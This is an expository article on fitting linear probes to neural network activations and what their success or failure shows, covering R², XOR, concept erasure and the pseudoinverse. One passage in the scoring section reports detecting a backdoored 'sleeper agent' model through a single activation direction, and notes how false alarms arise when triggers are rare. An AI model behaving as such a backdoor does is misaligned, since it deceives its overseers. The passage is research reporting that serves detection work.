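# Linear decodability of neural representations: how readout maps are fitted and what their success shows

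## What is a linear readout of a neural network?

A linear readout, or linear probe, is a weighted sum of the numbers inside a neural network, with the weights chosen to predict some quantity, such as whether a sentence is true or how far north a city lies. To fit one, a researcher runs inputs through the network, records the internal numbers, and looks for weights that predict the quantity from them, without changing the network itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing neural networks, and neuroscientists apply the same method to recordings from brains. Fitting a probe is usually quick, but it is harder to establish what a good prediction shows about the network, and researchers have drawn quite different conclusions.

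### Activations and the residual stream

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, and passes on a new list. The list that the network produces at one place for one input is called an activation. It is a vector with d entries, or a point in d-dimensional space.

In a language model, naming a place takes two pieces of information, because the model first cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and then carries a separate vector for each token up through the layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that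 the layers so far have added. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the attention part of the layer, which brings in information from other tokens. MLP is a small network that works on each token separately, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention output is added.

Whatever a layer writes into the stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so a quantity may remain in the stream long after the last computation that used it. The stream's individual coordinates are not special, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, rotate the weight matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically. A readout therefore uses all d coordinates, where d may be a few hundred in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

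### From activations to a prediction

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) fitted readouts for the coordinates of places, such as a city's latitude, from the activations of Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran each place's name through the model and took the activation at the last token, because the model processes text from left to right and only that activation depends on the whole name. At "Los" in "Los Angeles", for example, the name could still turn out to be Los Alamos. Their list of places around the world had 39,585 entries, and the activations had 4,096 dimensions in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

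For n names, stack the n activations as the rows of a matrix X, which then has n rows and d columns. Write the n latitudes as a column y, the target. A linear readout consists of a weight vector w, with one weight per dimension, and a constant term b. For an activation x it predicts

ŷ = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The constant term b is needed because an activation of all zeros need not correspond to latitude zero. Many formulas omit b because appending a 1 to every activation makes b one of the weights.

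In a three-dimensional example with invented numbers, the activation for Los Angeles is (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), the weights are (10, −5, 8) and the constant is 6. The predicted latitude is 5 + 6 + 16 + 6 = 33 degrees north. The true latitude is about 34, so the prediction is about one degree too low.

Researchers usually choose w and b by least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors, Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)², over the n names. Squaring treats errors to the north and south alike and gives large errors more weight, so one error of twenty degrees adds as much to the sum as four errors of ten degrees. When there are fewer names than dimensions, many weight vectors usually reach the same minimum, and a matrix called the pseudoinverse gives the shortest of them. Gurnee and Tegmark added a penalty on large weights.

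For a yes-or-no quantity, such as whether a city lies north of the equator, logistic classification passes the weighted sum through a curve that runs from 0 to 1, so that the predicted probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b)). The researcher picks the weights that make the known labels most probable. Because the curve changes only the scale of the output, the border between a predicted "yes" and "no" is still flat, at right angles to w.

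### Scoring a readout

A readout with thousands of adjustable weights can match the data it was fitted on but fail on other data. Researchers therefore split the inputs, fit w and b on one part, and score the readout on the rest, called the held-out data.

The choice of held-out data affects what a readout's score means. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, discuss a readout that tells cats from dogs using brain activity. Testing it on new recordings of the same pictures shows only that those pictures evoke different responses, which would be true even in the retina. To support a conclusion about cats and dogs in general, the test has to use new animals. With an artificial network, the weaker test is usually unavailable because the same name produces the same activation every time unless someone adds noise, so the held-out names have to be new.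 Near-duplicates can still leak across the split. For example, a readout fitted on "Riverside" has an unfair advantage when tested on "Riverside County". Gurnee and Tegmark tried to remove duplicates from their lists for this sort of reason.

For a numerical target the standard score is R², which compares the readout with the laziest possible guess, the average of the targets:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared misses) / (sum of squared distances of the targets from their average)

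A readout's R² score is 1 if its predictions are perfect, 0 if it always predicts the average, and below 0 if it does worse than that (scikit-learn manual, *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*).

R² depends on the choice of cities as well as on the size of the errors, because its denominator measures how spread out the targets are. A readout that is wrong by ten degrees (more than 1,000 kilometres) for every city would score about 0.92 on Los Angeles, Nairobi, Oslo and Sydney, but about −0.45 on Miami, Los Angeles, Chicago and Seattle. So an R² such as the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark found for places worldwide in their largest model does not translate directly into kilometres. They note that an error of 500 kilometres matters far more on the East Coast of the United States than in Siberia. They also report a second measure, which is the share of other places whose predicted positions fall closer to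 a place's true position than its own prediction does.

For yes-or-no targets, one can measure the share of correct answers, but that share depends on the threshold between "yes" and "no". The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a particular threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly picked "yes" case gets a higher score than a randomly picked "no" case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. MacDiarmid and colleagues scored each input by its activation's component along a single direction, and these scores separated triggered inputs from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.99. Even with such a high AUC, a detector can raise many false alarms when triggers are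 rare. If one input in 10,000 carries the trigger, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary inputs produces about a hundred false alarms for every triggered input.

### Where the practice came from

The method is much older than language models. In 1970, Humphrey, Schmidt and Thompson recorded several neurons at once in the motor cortex of a monkey making simple arm movements, and used them to predict measurements of the movement in real time (*Predicting measures of motor performance from multiple cortical spike trains*). *Intracortical Recording of Brain Activity for Control of Limb Prostheses* (Humphrey and Hochberg, 1995) explains how the early simulations of wrist force worked. The researchers took a weighted sum of the firing rates of three to five cells, delayed it to allow for the travel time of nerve signals, and smoothed it. The result followed the force at the wrist surprisingly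 well. Many thousands of neurons take part in producing such a contraction, so the sum predicted the movement without explaining how the brain produces it.

By 2005 the method looked much as it does now. In *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005) showed monkeys 77 pictures from eight categories and fitted linear classifiers to activity in a late stage of the visual system. With 256 recording sites, the classifiers correctly classified 94% of responses not used in fitting, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. Hung and colleagues added that the brain need not use the same coding scheme as their classifier.

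Engineers arrived at the same mathematics through reservoir computing, in which one builds a large network with fixed, mostly random connections, feeds it a signal, and trains only the weights that lead to the output. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) traces the approach as a unified field to two works, one by Herbert Jaeger in 2001 and one by Wolfgang Maass and colleagues in 2002. In *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, Jaeger (2001) drove a 100-unit network with a sine wave and fitted a readout to produce half the seventh power of that wave. The mean squared error on test data was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Jaeger's follow-up, *Adaptive Nonlinear System Identification with Echo State Networks*, describes how to compute the weights. The network's states form the rows of a matrix, X, and the pseudoinverse of X is multiplied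 by the desired outputs, y. A reservoir network's readout produces its output, whereas a probe on a language model is added from outside, so one has to ask whether the model itself uses what the probe reads.

The word "probe" comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They attached a separate linear classifier to each of many layers of image-recognition networks, without letting the classifiers influence the networks, and compared them to thermometers placed at many spots. In ResNet-50, a network trained to sort photographs into categories, the probes' error on validation images fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last measured layer. But in a small network for handwritten digits, the random early layers lowered a probe's test error from 8% to 2% before the network was trained. A probe can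 therefore do well, and even improve at later layers, when the network hasn't learned anything.

Language researchers had begun using linear classifiers at about the same time. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) identifies two papers from 2015 as perhaps the first examples. They predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word embeddings, the fixed vectors that represented words in earlier language software.

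### Four claims that a good readout may seem to support

Alain and Bengio presented the probe as a way to find out whether a part of a network contains information about some factor. Later work has often drawn stronger conclusions from probes. Belinkov lists papers that took good accuracy as evidence about the "quality" of a network's representations or the "readability" of information in them, often without defining the terms, and some that took it to show how the network does its task. A successful probe for latitude could be taken to support at least four different claims.

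1. Latitude can be predicted from the activations. Held-out accuracy bears on this directly.
2. The network stores latitude in a particular direction, so that activations shift along that direction as cities lie further north. The fitted w is also a direction, but it is the one that best reads latitude out, and the two need not coincide.
3. The network uses latitude: some later computation depends on it, and changing it inside the running network would change the output. A probe never touches the later computation. Gurnee and Tegmark state outright that linear decodability does not imply use.
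4. The network represents latitude. Kriegeskorte and Douglas reserve the word for a pattern of activity that has the function of conveying information to later stages, which use it to produce successful behaviour. On that definition a quantity that nothing downstream uses is not represented, however well a probe predicts it.

A later claim in this list can be true even if an earlier one is false. For example, a network might use latitude in a form that no weighted sum can pick up, and then the third claim would hold although the linear readout failed. Barez and colleagues therefore warn against inferring from a probe's low accuracy that a property is absent. They accept probing as evidence that information is present, but not, on its own, as evidence that the network uses it. They express the acceptable conclusion by saying that the property "is encoded", which readers can easily take to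 mean the second claim, or even the fourth, when the evidence supports only the first. The following sections examine the claims in turn, starting with what it takes for a quantity to count as linearly decodable.

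## When is a quantity linearly decodable, and why insist on a linear map?

In the strictest sense, a quantity is linearly decodable on a set of inputs if some linear readout reproduces every value exactly, so that y = Xw + b. If we add a column of ones to X for the constant b, this means that y lies in the column space of X, the set of all weighted sums of X's columns.

A made-up network with two-dimensional activations shows how demanding this is. Suppose that its activations on four inputs are (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). A readout with weights w₁ and w₂ and constant b then outputs

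b,  b + w₂,  b + w₁,  b + w₁ + w₂

The first and last outputs add up to the same number as the middle two for any choice of weights. A linear readout can match a target exactly if and only if the target has this property.

Measured quantities such as latitude almost never pass this test, so researchers use an approximate version, which requires the best linear readout to reach a stated R², such as 0.9. For yes-or-no labels, it matters only which side of the threshold the readout falls on. Two classes are linearly separable if some weights and constant make w·x + b positive for every input in one class and negative for every input in the other. Geometrically, this means that a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) separates the two classes.

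| Target | Values on the four inputs | Exactly decodable | Best R² | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 0, 0, 1, 1 | yes | 1 | yes |
| Both bits are 1 ("and") | 0, 0, 0, 1 | no | 0.67 | yes |
| Exactly one bit is 1 ("exclusive-or") | 0, 1, 1, 0 | no | 0 | no |

For "and", least squares predicts −0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.75. Every prediction is off by 0.25, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies all four inputs correctly. So a linear readout can classify perfectly even when its R² is mediocre.

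A classifier can do better than chance even when the classes are not separable. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that with brain recordings it is hard to tell whether the errors come from noisy measurements or from classes that really overlap. Artificial networks have no such noise, so any error that remains after the best possible fit means that the classes are not separable. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) measure how far classes are from being separable in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*. They consider only boundaries that keep all of one class on one side, and count the fewest members of the other class that end up on that side too. This number is zero for "and" and one for exclusive-or.

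### Two readable bits and their exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the standard example of a quantity that the activations fully determine but no linear readout can decode. To separate its classes, a readout would need negative outputs at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and positive outputs at (0, 1) and (1, 0). But a linear readout gives both pairs of outputs the same sum, and two negative numbers cannot have the same sum as two positive ones. Least squares predicts ½, the average, for every input.

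One more coordinate changes this. If the network also computes the product x₁x₂, the four activations become (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), and the weighted sum

x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

equals the exclusive-or on all of them. The product carries no news, since anyone who has the two bits can work it out. It only puts what was already there into a form that a weighted sum can reach.

Network layers can easily compute such a coordinate. Most layers apply a linear map and then a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. One common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When x₁ and x₂ are bits, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂.

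### What the answer depends on

"The network encodes latitude linearly" is therefore an incomplete statement. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, propose that such a claim should name the model, the place in the model, the quantity, the distribution of inputs, the measure of error and the error one is willing to tolerate. The claim is then that some W and b satisfy

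average error of (Wx + b) as a prediction of y ≤ ε

over that distribution, where ε is the tolerance. Their complaint about looser versions, such as "some features are linear", is that no experiment could refute them, because a counterexample can always count as one of the other features.

The choice of inputs alone can determine whether a quantity is linearly decodable. Without (1, 1), the exclusive-or of the other three inputs above is simply x₁ + x₂, so a linear readout is perfect even though the network and its activations are unchanged. Lee and colleagues give a real example from older word embeddings, where researchers solved analogies ("king" is to "queen" as "man" is to what?) by adding and subtracting word vectors. GloVe embeddings got 75% right on the usual tests but less than 30% on a larger and more varied set.

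Linear decodability can change from layer to layer because of the network's nonlinear functions. A linear map that loses no dimensions leaves linear separability unchanged, since every linear readout of the old coordinates has an equivalent in the new ones. Wei and colleagues prove this for their measure and show that the nonlinear function that follows can separate more examples or undo an earlier separation. A quantity may therefore become linearly decodable at one layer and stop being so at a later one. In language models, linear readouts have tended to work best in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

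How the target is encoded matters just as much. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that some language models arrange the days of the week in order on a circle, within a plane in activation space. Suppose a readout can use only this plane, and number the days from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), so that day k sits at (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7). The best linear readout of k then has an R² of only about 0.66. It puts Monday at 2 and Sunday at 4, because the two days are neighbours on the circle but their numbers are the furthest apart. A linear readout of the cosine and sine of the angle, however, is perfect. Engels and colleagues set up their own probe this way, as a linear map with two outputs. They consider the circle linear in that it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, but nonlinear in that no single direction captures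 it.

A similar choice misled researchers who studied Othello-GPT, a transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy. Li and colleagues (2022) had recovered the colours with nonlinear probes, which made a nonlinear code look likely. Then, as Lee and colleagues recount, Nanda and colleagues (2023) asked whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and linear probes reached 99%. The exclusive-or accounts for the difference. A stone is black if it belongs to the player about to move and Black is about to move, or if neither is the case. Colour is therefore a combination of two bits, ownership and turn, that no weighted sum of the two can express. (The probes also had to recognise empty squares, for which colour is irrelevant, so they could score well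 above 50% without it.)

### The covariance test

Under squared error, some linear readout predicts a quantity y better than a constant guess if and only if y covaries with at least one coordinate x_j of the activations. Reaching a high R², such as 0.9, may be harder. The covariance of x_j and y is the average of (x_j − mean of x_j)(y − mean of y). It is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

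To prove this, write c for the vector of the d covariances between the coordinates and y, and Σ for the d × d matrix of the coordinates' covariances with one another. For any weights w, the best constant b makes the average prediction equal the average of y. With that b, the mean squared error is

E(w) = Var(y) − 2w·c + wᵀΣw

The first term, the variance of y, is the error from always guessing the average of y, which is the best constant guess. The last term is the variance of the readout's output, so it cannot be negative.

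Suppose first that c = 0. Then the middle term vanishes and E(w) is at least Var(y) for every w, so no readout has a lower error than the constant.

Now suppose that c is not zero, and take w = tc for a small positive number t. The error is

E(tc) = Var(y) − 2t|c|² + t²cᵀΣc

For small enough t, the t² term is smaller than the t term, so the error falls below Var(y). Some readout therefore beats the constant.

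Zero covariance is much weaker than independence. If a coordinate x takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and y = x², then x determines y, but their covariance is zero and the best linear readout of y from x is a constant. The exclusive-or of two independent fair bits also has zero covariance with each bit.

The test also has a practical weakness, because it concerns the true covariances over the whole distribution of inputs, and covariances in a finite sample are almost never exactly zero. On the data used for fitting, some readout will therefore nearly always do better than predicting the average, even for a target of random numbers, and its fit will improve as the number of dimensions grows.

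### Erasing linear decodability

Class labels have a matching test. If z is 1 for a share p of the inputs and 0 for the rest, its covariances with the coordinates are

c = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes. They all vanish exactly when the two averages coincide. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that the same condition decides the matter well beyond squared error: no linear readout beats the best constant under any convex loss, including the one used in logistic classification, if and only if the class averages are equal. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, call activations that meet this condition linearly guarded.

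One half of the proof relies on the loss being convex, which means that the loss at an average score never exceeds the average of the losses. When the class averages are equal, any linear readout has the same average output in both classes. By convexity, replacing every output with that average cannot raise the average loss in either class, so a constant does at least as well as the readout.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can score above chance even when the two classes have the same average. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1 and −2 on some coordinate and the other has −1, −1 and 2. Both average zero, and logistic regression will return a constant, but a cut at zero classifies two thirds of each class correctly. He et al. warn that, similarly, a linear score can have an AUC other than 0.5 when the class averages are equal.

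Belrose and colleagues used the result to build an eraser, also called LEACE, that makes a label undetectable to linear classifiers while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no label, with δ = μ₁ − μ₀, μ the overall average and Σ⁺ the pseudoinverse of Σ, one can write the edit as

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁺(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁺δ]

The eraser shifts each activation along the line between the two class averages, by an amount proportional to the output of the best least-squares probe for the label. This makes the averages coincide while removing only one direction out of perhaps thousands.

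A lot of information about a concept can remain after linear erasure. In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) applied LEACE to activations from the middle layer of 13 language models. In each model they erased three concepts, one at a time: the gender of the person in a short biography, the safety of a response, and sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear). They then trained a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units to recover the label and tested it on held-out examples. Across the 39 combinations of model and concept, the network beat always guessing the more common class by about 19 percentage points on average. The exception was sycophancy, which linear erasure was enough to remove.

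Even linear readouts can recover an erased label if they work on only part of the data. He and colleagues studied chest X-rays, where the aim was to hide whether a patient had a chest tube while letting recipients of the data study collapsed lungs, a diagnosis correlated with having a tube. After LEACE, tube status was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Three quarters of the patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, and one quarter of those without. After erasure, some coordinate has these values:

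| | No tube | Tube |
|---|---|---|
| Lung not collapsed | 2 | 3 |
| Lung collapsed | 0 | 1 |

The average is 1.5 both for patients with a tube (¾ × 1 + ¼ × 3) and for patients without one (¾ × 2 + ¼ × 0), so the activations pass the test. Yet within each diagnosis the tube adds exactly 1. He and colleagues prove that, whenever the two labels are associated, any edit that hides the attribute from linear readouts both overall and within each diagnosis must also remove every linear trace of the diagnosis. They add that LEACE's guarantee holds on the data used to fit it, but not necessarily on new data.

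An edit can make the label easier to find. The research group EleutherAI published a variant, *Oracle LEACE*, that uses each example's true label to edit it, and warned that this can increase the information available to nonlinear readouts. Suppose that a coordinate is always 0 or 1 and averages 0.3 in one class and 0.7 in the other. If the classes are equally common, nobody can guess the class from this coordinate with more than 70% accuracy. Subtracting each class's average from its examples leaves the values −0.3 and 0.7 in the first class and −0.7 and 0.3 in the second. Both classes now average zero, so no linear readout beats a constant under a convex loss, but anyone can tell the class from the exact value.

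### Why not use the strongest probe available?

If a small neural network can find what a linear readout misses, it may seem perverse to insist on the linear one. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, made this case for probes of grammatical properties. In their view the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a property T and the activations R,

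I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T beforehand and H(T | R) is the uncertainty left once one has the activation. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. But the average log loss of any probe is at least as large, so each probe gives a lower bound on the information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. It follows that one should always use the strongest probe one can train. Others had worried that a strong probe might learn the grammatical task by itself instead of revealing what the activations contain. From the standpoint of information, Pimentel and colleagues reply, there is no difference between the two.

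They then turn the argument against probing itself. Processing cannot add information, so a network's activations hold no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is practically certain, the activations also hold no less. A perfect probe would therefore find exactly as much in the raw text as in any layer that keeps sentences distinct, even if the network were untrained. We would learn something about language from its success, but little about the network.

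Their experiments support part of the worry. They compared the language model BERT with a control that had access only to the word, not its context. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of eleven languages. Its advantage was more consistent for the grammatical relations between pairs of words, but never exceeded 12%. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information as the control, because they determine the word. Yet the estimate was often no higher, which shows how much these figures depend on the probe and the amount of data, even in a framework meant to remove that dependence.

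The argument is sound if mutual information is what one wants to know. The main reply is to measure something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from an encrypted message. By Shannon's definition, an intercepted message contains full information about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computation would reveal them. For anyone without the key it is worthless. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family V of allowed predictors and define the usable information as the improvement that the family can get out of x:

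I_V(x → y) = (lowest average log loss in V without x) − (lowest average log loss in V with x)

If V contains every possible predictor, the usable information is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear readouts that each predict a bell curve of fixed width (variance ½) around w·x + b, the log loss is the squared error plus a constant. The usable information then equals Var(y) − E(w) for the best w, or R² × Var(y). So the R² of a linear probe measures the information available to an observer who can only form weighted sums. By the covariance test, R² is zero exactly when all the covariances are zero.

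Processing can increase usable information, as decryption does. The two bits determine their exclusive-or, so with four equally likely inputs the mutual information is one bit, with or without the product coordinate. Adding that coordinate raises the information that a linear readout can use from 0 to ¼, the full variance of the target. A linear probe can therefore detect processing that the ideal probe of Pimentel and colleagues cannot. They had acknowledged that the field needed a formal definition of ease of extraction. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the idea to language models by measuring how much usable information the activations add beyond a baseline.

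Nothing so far requires the map to be linear. The usual reason for choosing a linear one comes from how networks are built. In each layer of a transformer, attention and the MLP both begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so each unit receives a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, apart from a rescaling. A unit in the next layer could therefore read in one step anything that a linear probe can read. Kriegeskorte and Douglas make the same argument about neurons, and note that researchers call information in this form "explicit". A linear probe can also compute little itself, so its success is due mostly to the network's computation or to the form of the input. Comparing it with the same kind of probe on the raw input helps to distinguish the two, although Alain and Bengio found with handwritten digits that even random layers can improve a linear readout.

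This reason has a limit, because the next layer also applies a nonlinearity to its weighted sums. Two of its units are enough to compute an exclusive-or, as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), so a network can use quantities that no linear probe would find. Linear decodability is a convenient and fairly strict standard of accessibility, and a quantity that fails it may still be accessible to the network.

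Another reply is to measure the effort of fitting the probe instead of restricting the probe in advance. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) imagine two people who both have the activations. Only one has the labels, and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. In one version of the scheme, the sender transmits a first batch of labels uncompressed, and both people fit the same probe to it. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next batch, both refit the probe on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. The description length is the total number of bits sent.

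Suppose probes on two layers are trained on 1,000 yes-or-no labels and both reach 95% accuracy, the first after 50 examples and the second after 600. Each label takes one bit to encode before that point and about 0.29 bits after it, so the totals are roughly 320 and 715 bits. The final accuracies are equal, but the description length is shorter for the layer from which the property is easier to learn, however the layer encodes it. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use description length alongside accuracy to judge how thoroughly their method removes a concept.

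### What a failed probe shows

When a linear probe for some property does no better than guessing, the result directly shows only that the fitting procedure found no useful weighted sum with this coding of the target, these inputs, this layer and this much data. Least squares and logistic classification reliably find the best weights for the data used to fit them, so if such a probe fails even on those data, no weighted sum fits them well. If it fits those data well and fails only on held-out inputs, the cause may just be too few examples.

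Stronger probes don't come with this assurance. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari and colleagues describe an eraser that reduced their neural-network probes to chance accuracy. A kernel classifier, which decides by comparing each example with the training examples, still recovered the attribute with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks had missed it because they were hard to train. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that, with earlier nonlinear erasers, a low probe score doesn't show whether an attribute is gone or only harder to recover.

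A linear map that partly succeeds can also understate how much information the activations contain. Hewitt and Manning (2019) found a linear map of a language model's activations that makes the distances between words approximate their distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. In *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, White and colleagues (2021) replaced the linear comparison with a kernel, without adding any parameters, and recovered the trees better in all six languages they tested. They concluded that the model encodes at least part of its syntax nonlinearly. A kernel method amounts to a linear readout from a large set of nonlinear functions of the activation, so it does much the same as the product coordinate in the exclusive-or example.

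A model's behaviour sometimes shows that it has information that a linear map fails to recover. Lee and colleagues describe experiments that looked for a linear map from the activation for a country or company to the model's vector for its capital or chief executive. Such a map worked for capitals but not for chief executives, although the models had learned both kinds of fact well. The failure alone could have suggested that the models had not learned who ran the companies.

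Showing that information is absent from an activation requires an argument about everything that could affect the activation, because no finite number of failed probes is enough. Such an argument is occasionally possible. For example, the activation at "Los" in "Los Angeles" cannot depend on the next word, so a probe that predicts the city from it can only be using what the words up to and including "Los" make likely.

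If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds, the information is present, but the nonlinear probe may have done the last part of the computation. In Othello-GPT, nonlinear probes found the colours of the stones. The later linear result suggests that the probes computed colour from each stone's ownership and whose turn it was, and that the network may never have computed colour.

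## Why does the pseudoinverse give the readout with the smallest weights?

When the activations have more dimensions than the dataset has inputs, infinitely many readouts have the smallest possible squared error, and they can give different outputs for a new input. The pseudoinverse gives the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum.

### How the data can leave the weights open

Leave out the constant b for the moment, so that the readout's outputs on the whole dataset are Xw. Least squares minimizes |y − Xw|², the squared length of the vector of errors. Changing w by a small vector e changes this quantity to

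|y − Xw|² − 2eᵀXᵀ(y − Xw) + |Xe|²

At the minimum, no small e may lower the total, so the middle term has to vanish for every e. That requires Xᵀ(y − Xw) = 0, or

XᵀXw = Xᵀy

These d equations are called the normal equations. They require the error vector to be perpendicular to every column of X, so no coordinate of the activations can account for any more of the error.

The number of solutions depends on the rank r of X, the number of independent directions the activations span. The rank cannot exceed n or d. If r = d, the matrix XᵀX has an inverse and the only solution is w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Gurnee and Tegmark's list of places has several times more names than the activations have dimensions, so it can in principle determine every weight.

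Suppose that r is smaller than d and that w and w′ both solve the equations. Their difference z = w′ − w satisfies XᵀXz = 0. Multiplying by zᵀ gives |Xz|² = 0, so Xz = 0, and z has a zero inner product with every activation. The vectors with this property make up the null space of X, which has d − r dimensions. Conversely, adding any of them to a solution leaves all the outputs, and therefore all the errors, unchanged. A probe fitted to 500 sentences with 8,192-dimensional activations has a null space of at least 7,692 dimensions.

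A dataset of two activations is enough to show the effect. Let the activations be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), with targets 1 and 2. The readout has to satisfy w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 2, two equations for three weights. One solution is (0, 1, 1). The vector (1, 1, −1) has a zero inner product with both activations, so every solution has the form

w = (0, 1, 1) + t(1, 1, −1)

for some number t, and its squared length is t² + (1 + t)² + (1 − t)² = 2 + 3t².

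| t | Readout | Squared length | Outputs on the two activations | Output on (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 0, 2) | 5 | 1 and 2 | −1 |
| 0 | (0, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 and 2 | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 5 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 10 | (10, 11, −9) | 302 | 1 and 2 | 10 |

All these readouts fit the data perfectly, but they can output any number on the new activation (1, 0, 0). The readout with the smallest weights has t = 0.

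### The pseudoinverse as a sum over directions

The singular value decomposition separates what the data determine from what they leave open. It writes any matrix X of rank r as

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ_r u_r v_rᵀ

Each vᵢ is a direction in activation space, and each uᵢ is a list with one entry per input. The v's are unit vectors perpendicular to one another, and so are the u's. The singular values σᵢ are positive. The entries of Xvᵢ are the activations' components along vᵢ. Because Xvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ and uᵢ has length 1, the squares of these components sum to σᵢ². A large singular value therefore means that the activations extend far along vᵢ.

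Any weight vector is a combination a₁v₁ + … + a_r v_r plus some z in the null space. Its outputs are

Xw = a₁σ₁u₁ + … + a_rσ_r u_r

which no longer contain z. Since the u's are perpendicular, each coefficient can be fitted separately, and the squared error is smallest when aᵢσᵢ = uᵢ·y. The least-squares readouts are therefore

w = (u₁·y / σ₁)v₁ + … + (u_r·y / σ_r)v_r + z

with z free. The pseudoinverse readout X⁺y is the one with z = 0, so X⁺ is the sum of the matrices (1/σᵢ)vᵢuᵢᵀ.

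In the example, v₁ points along (1, 1, 2), the sum of the two activations, and v₂ along (1, −1, 0), their difference. The singular values are √3 and 1, and the sum becomes

w = ½(1, 1, 2) − ½(1, −1, 0) = (0, 1, 1)

The factor 1/σᵢ appears because a direction along which the activations vary little needs a large weight to produce a given change in the output. This factor also magnifies any noise in the targets along that direction, so researchers often penalize large weights or drop the smallest singular values.

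The usual definition of the pseudoinverse does not mention singular values. E. H. Moore introduced the matrix in 1920 and Roger Penrose rediscovered it in 1955, as Barata and Hussein (2011) recount in *The Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse. A Tutorial Review of the Theory*. It is the only matrix that meets four conditions:

1. XX⁺X = X
2. X⁺XX⁺ = X⁺
3. XX⁺ is symmetric
4. X⁺X is symmetric

The last condition, that GX is symmetric, makes the readout short. In the example, let G have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Then XG is the identity matrix, so G meets the first three conditions and Gy fits both targets exactly. But GX is not symmetric, and Gy is (1, 2, 0), the longer readout with t = 1.

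### Why every other solution is longer

The pseudoinverse readout m = X⁺y is a weighted sum of the vectors vᵢ. Each vᵢ equals Xᵀuᵢ/σᵢ, which is a weighted sum of the activations, so m is one too. The set of all such sums is the row space of X. Any z in the null space of X has zero inner product with every activation, and therefore with m.

Every other solution has the form m + z with z not zero, and its squared length is

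|m + z|² = |m|² + 2m·z + |z|² = |m|² + |z|²

This is larger than |m|², so m is the unique shortest solution. This holds whenever all solutions have the same outputs on the data, even if no linear readout can match the targets exactly.

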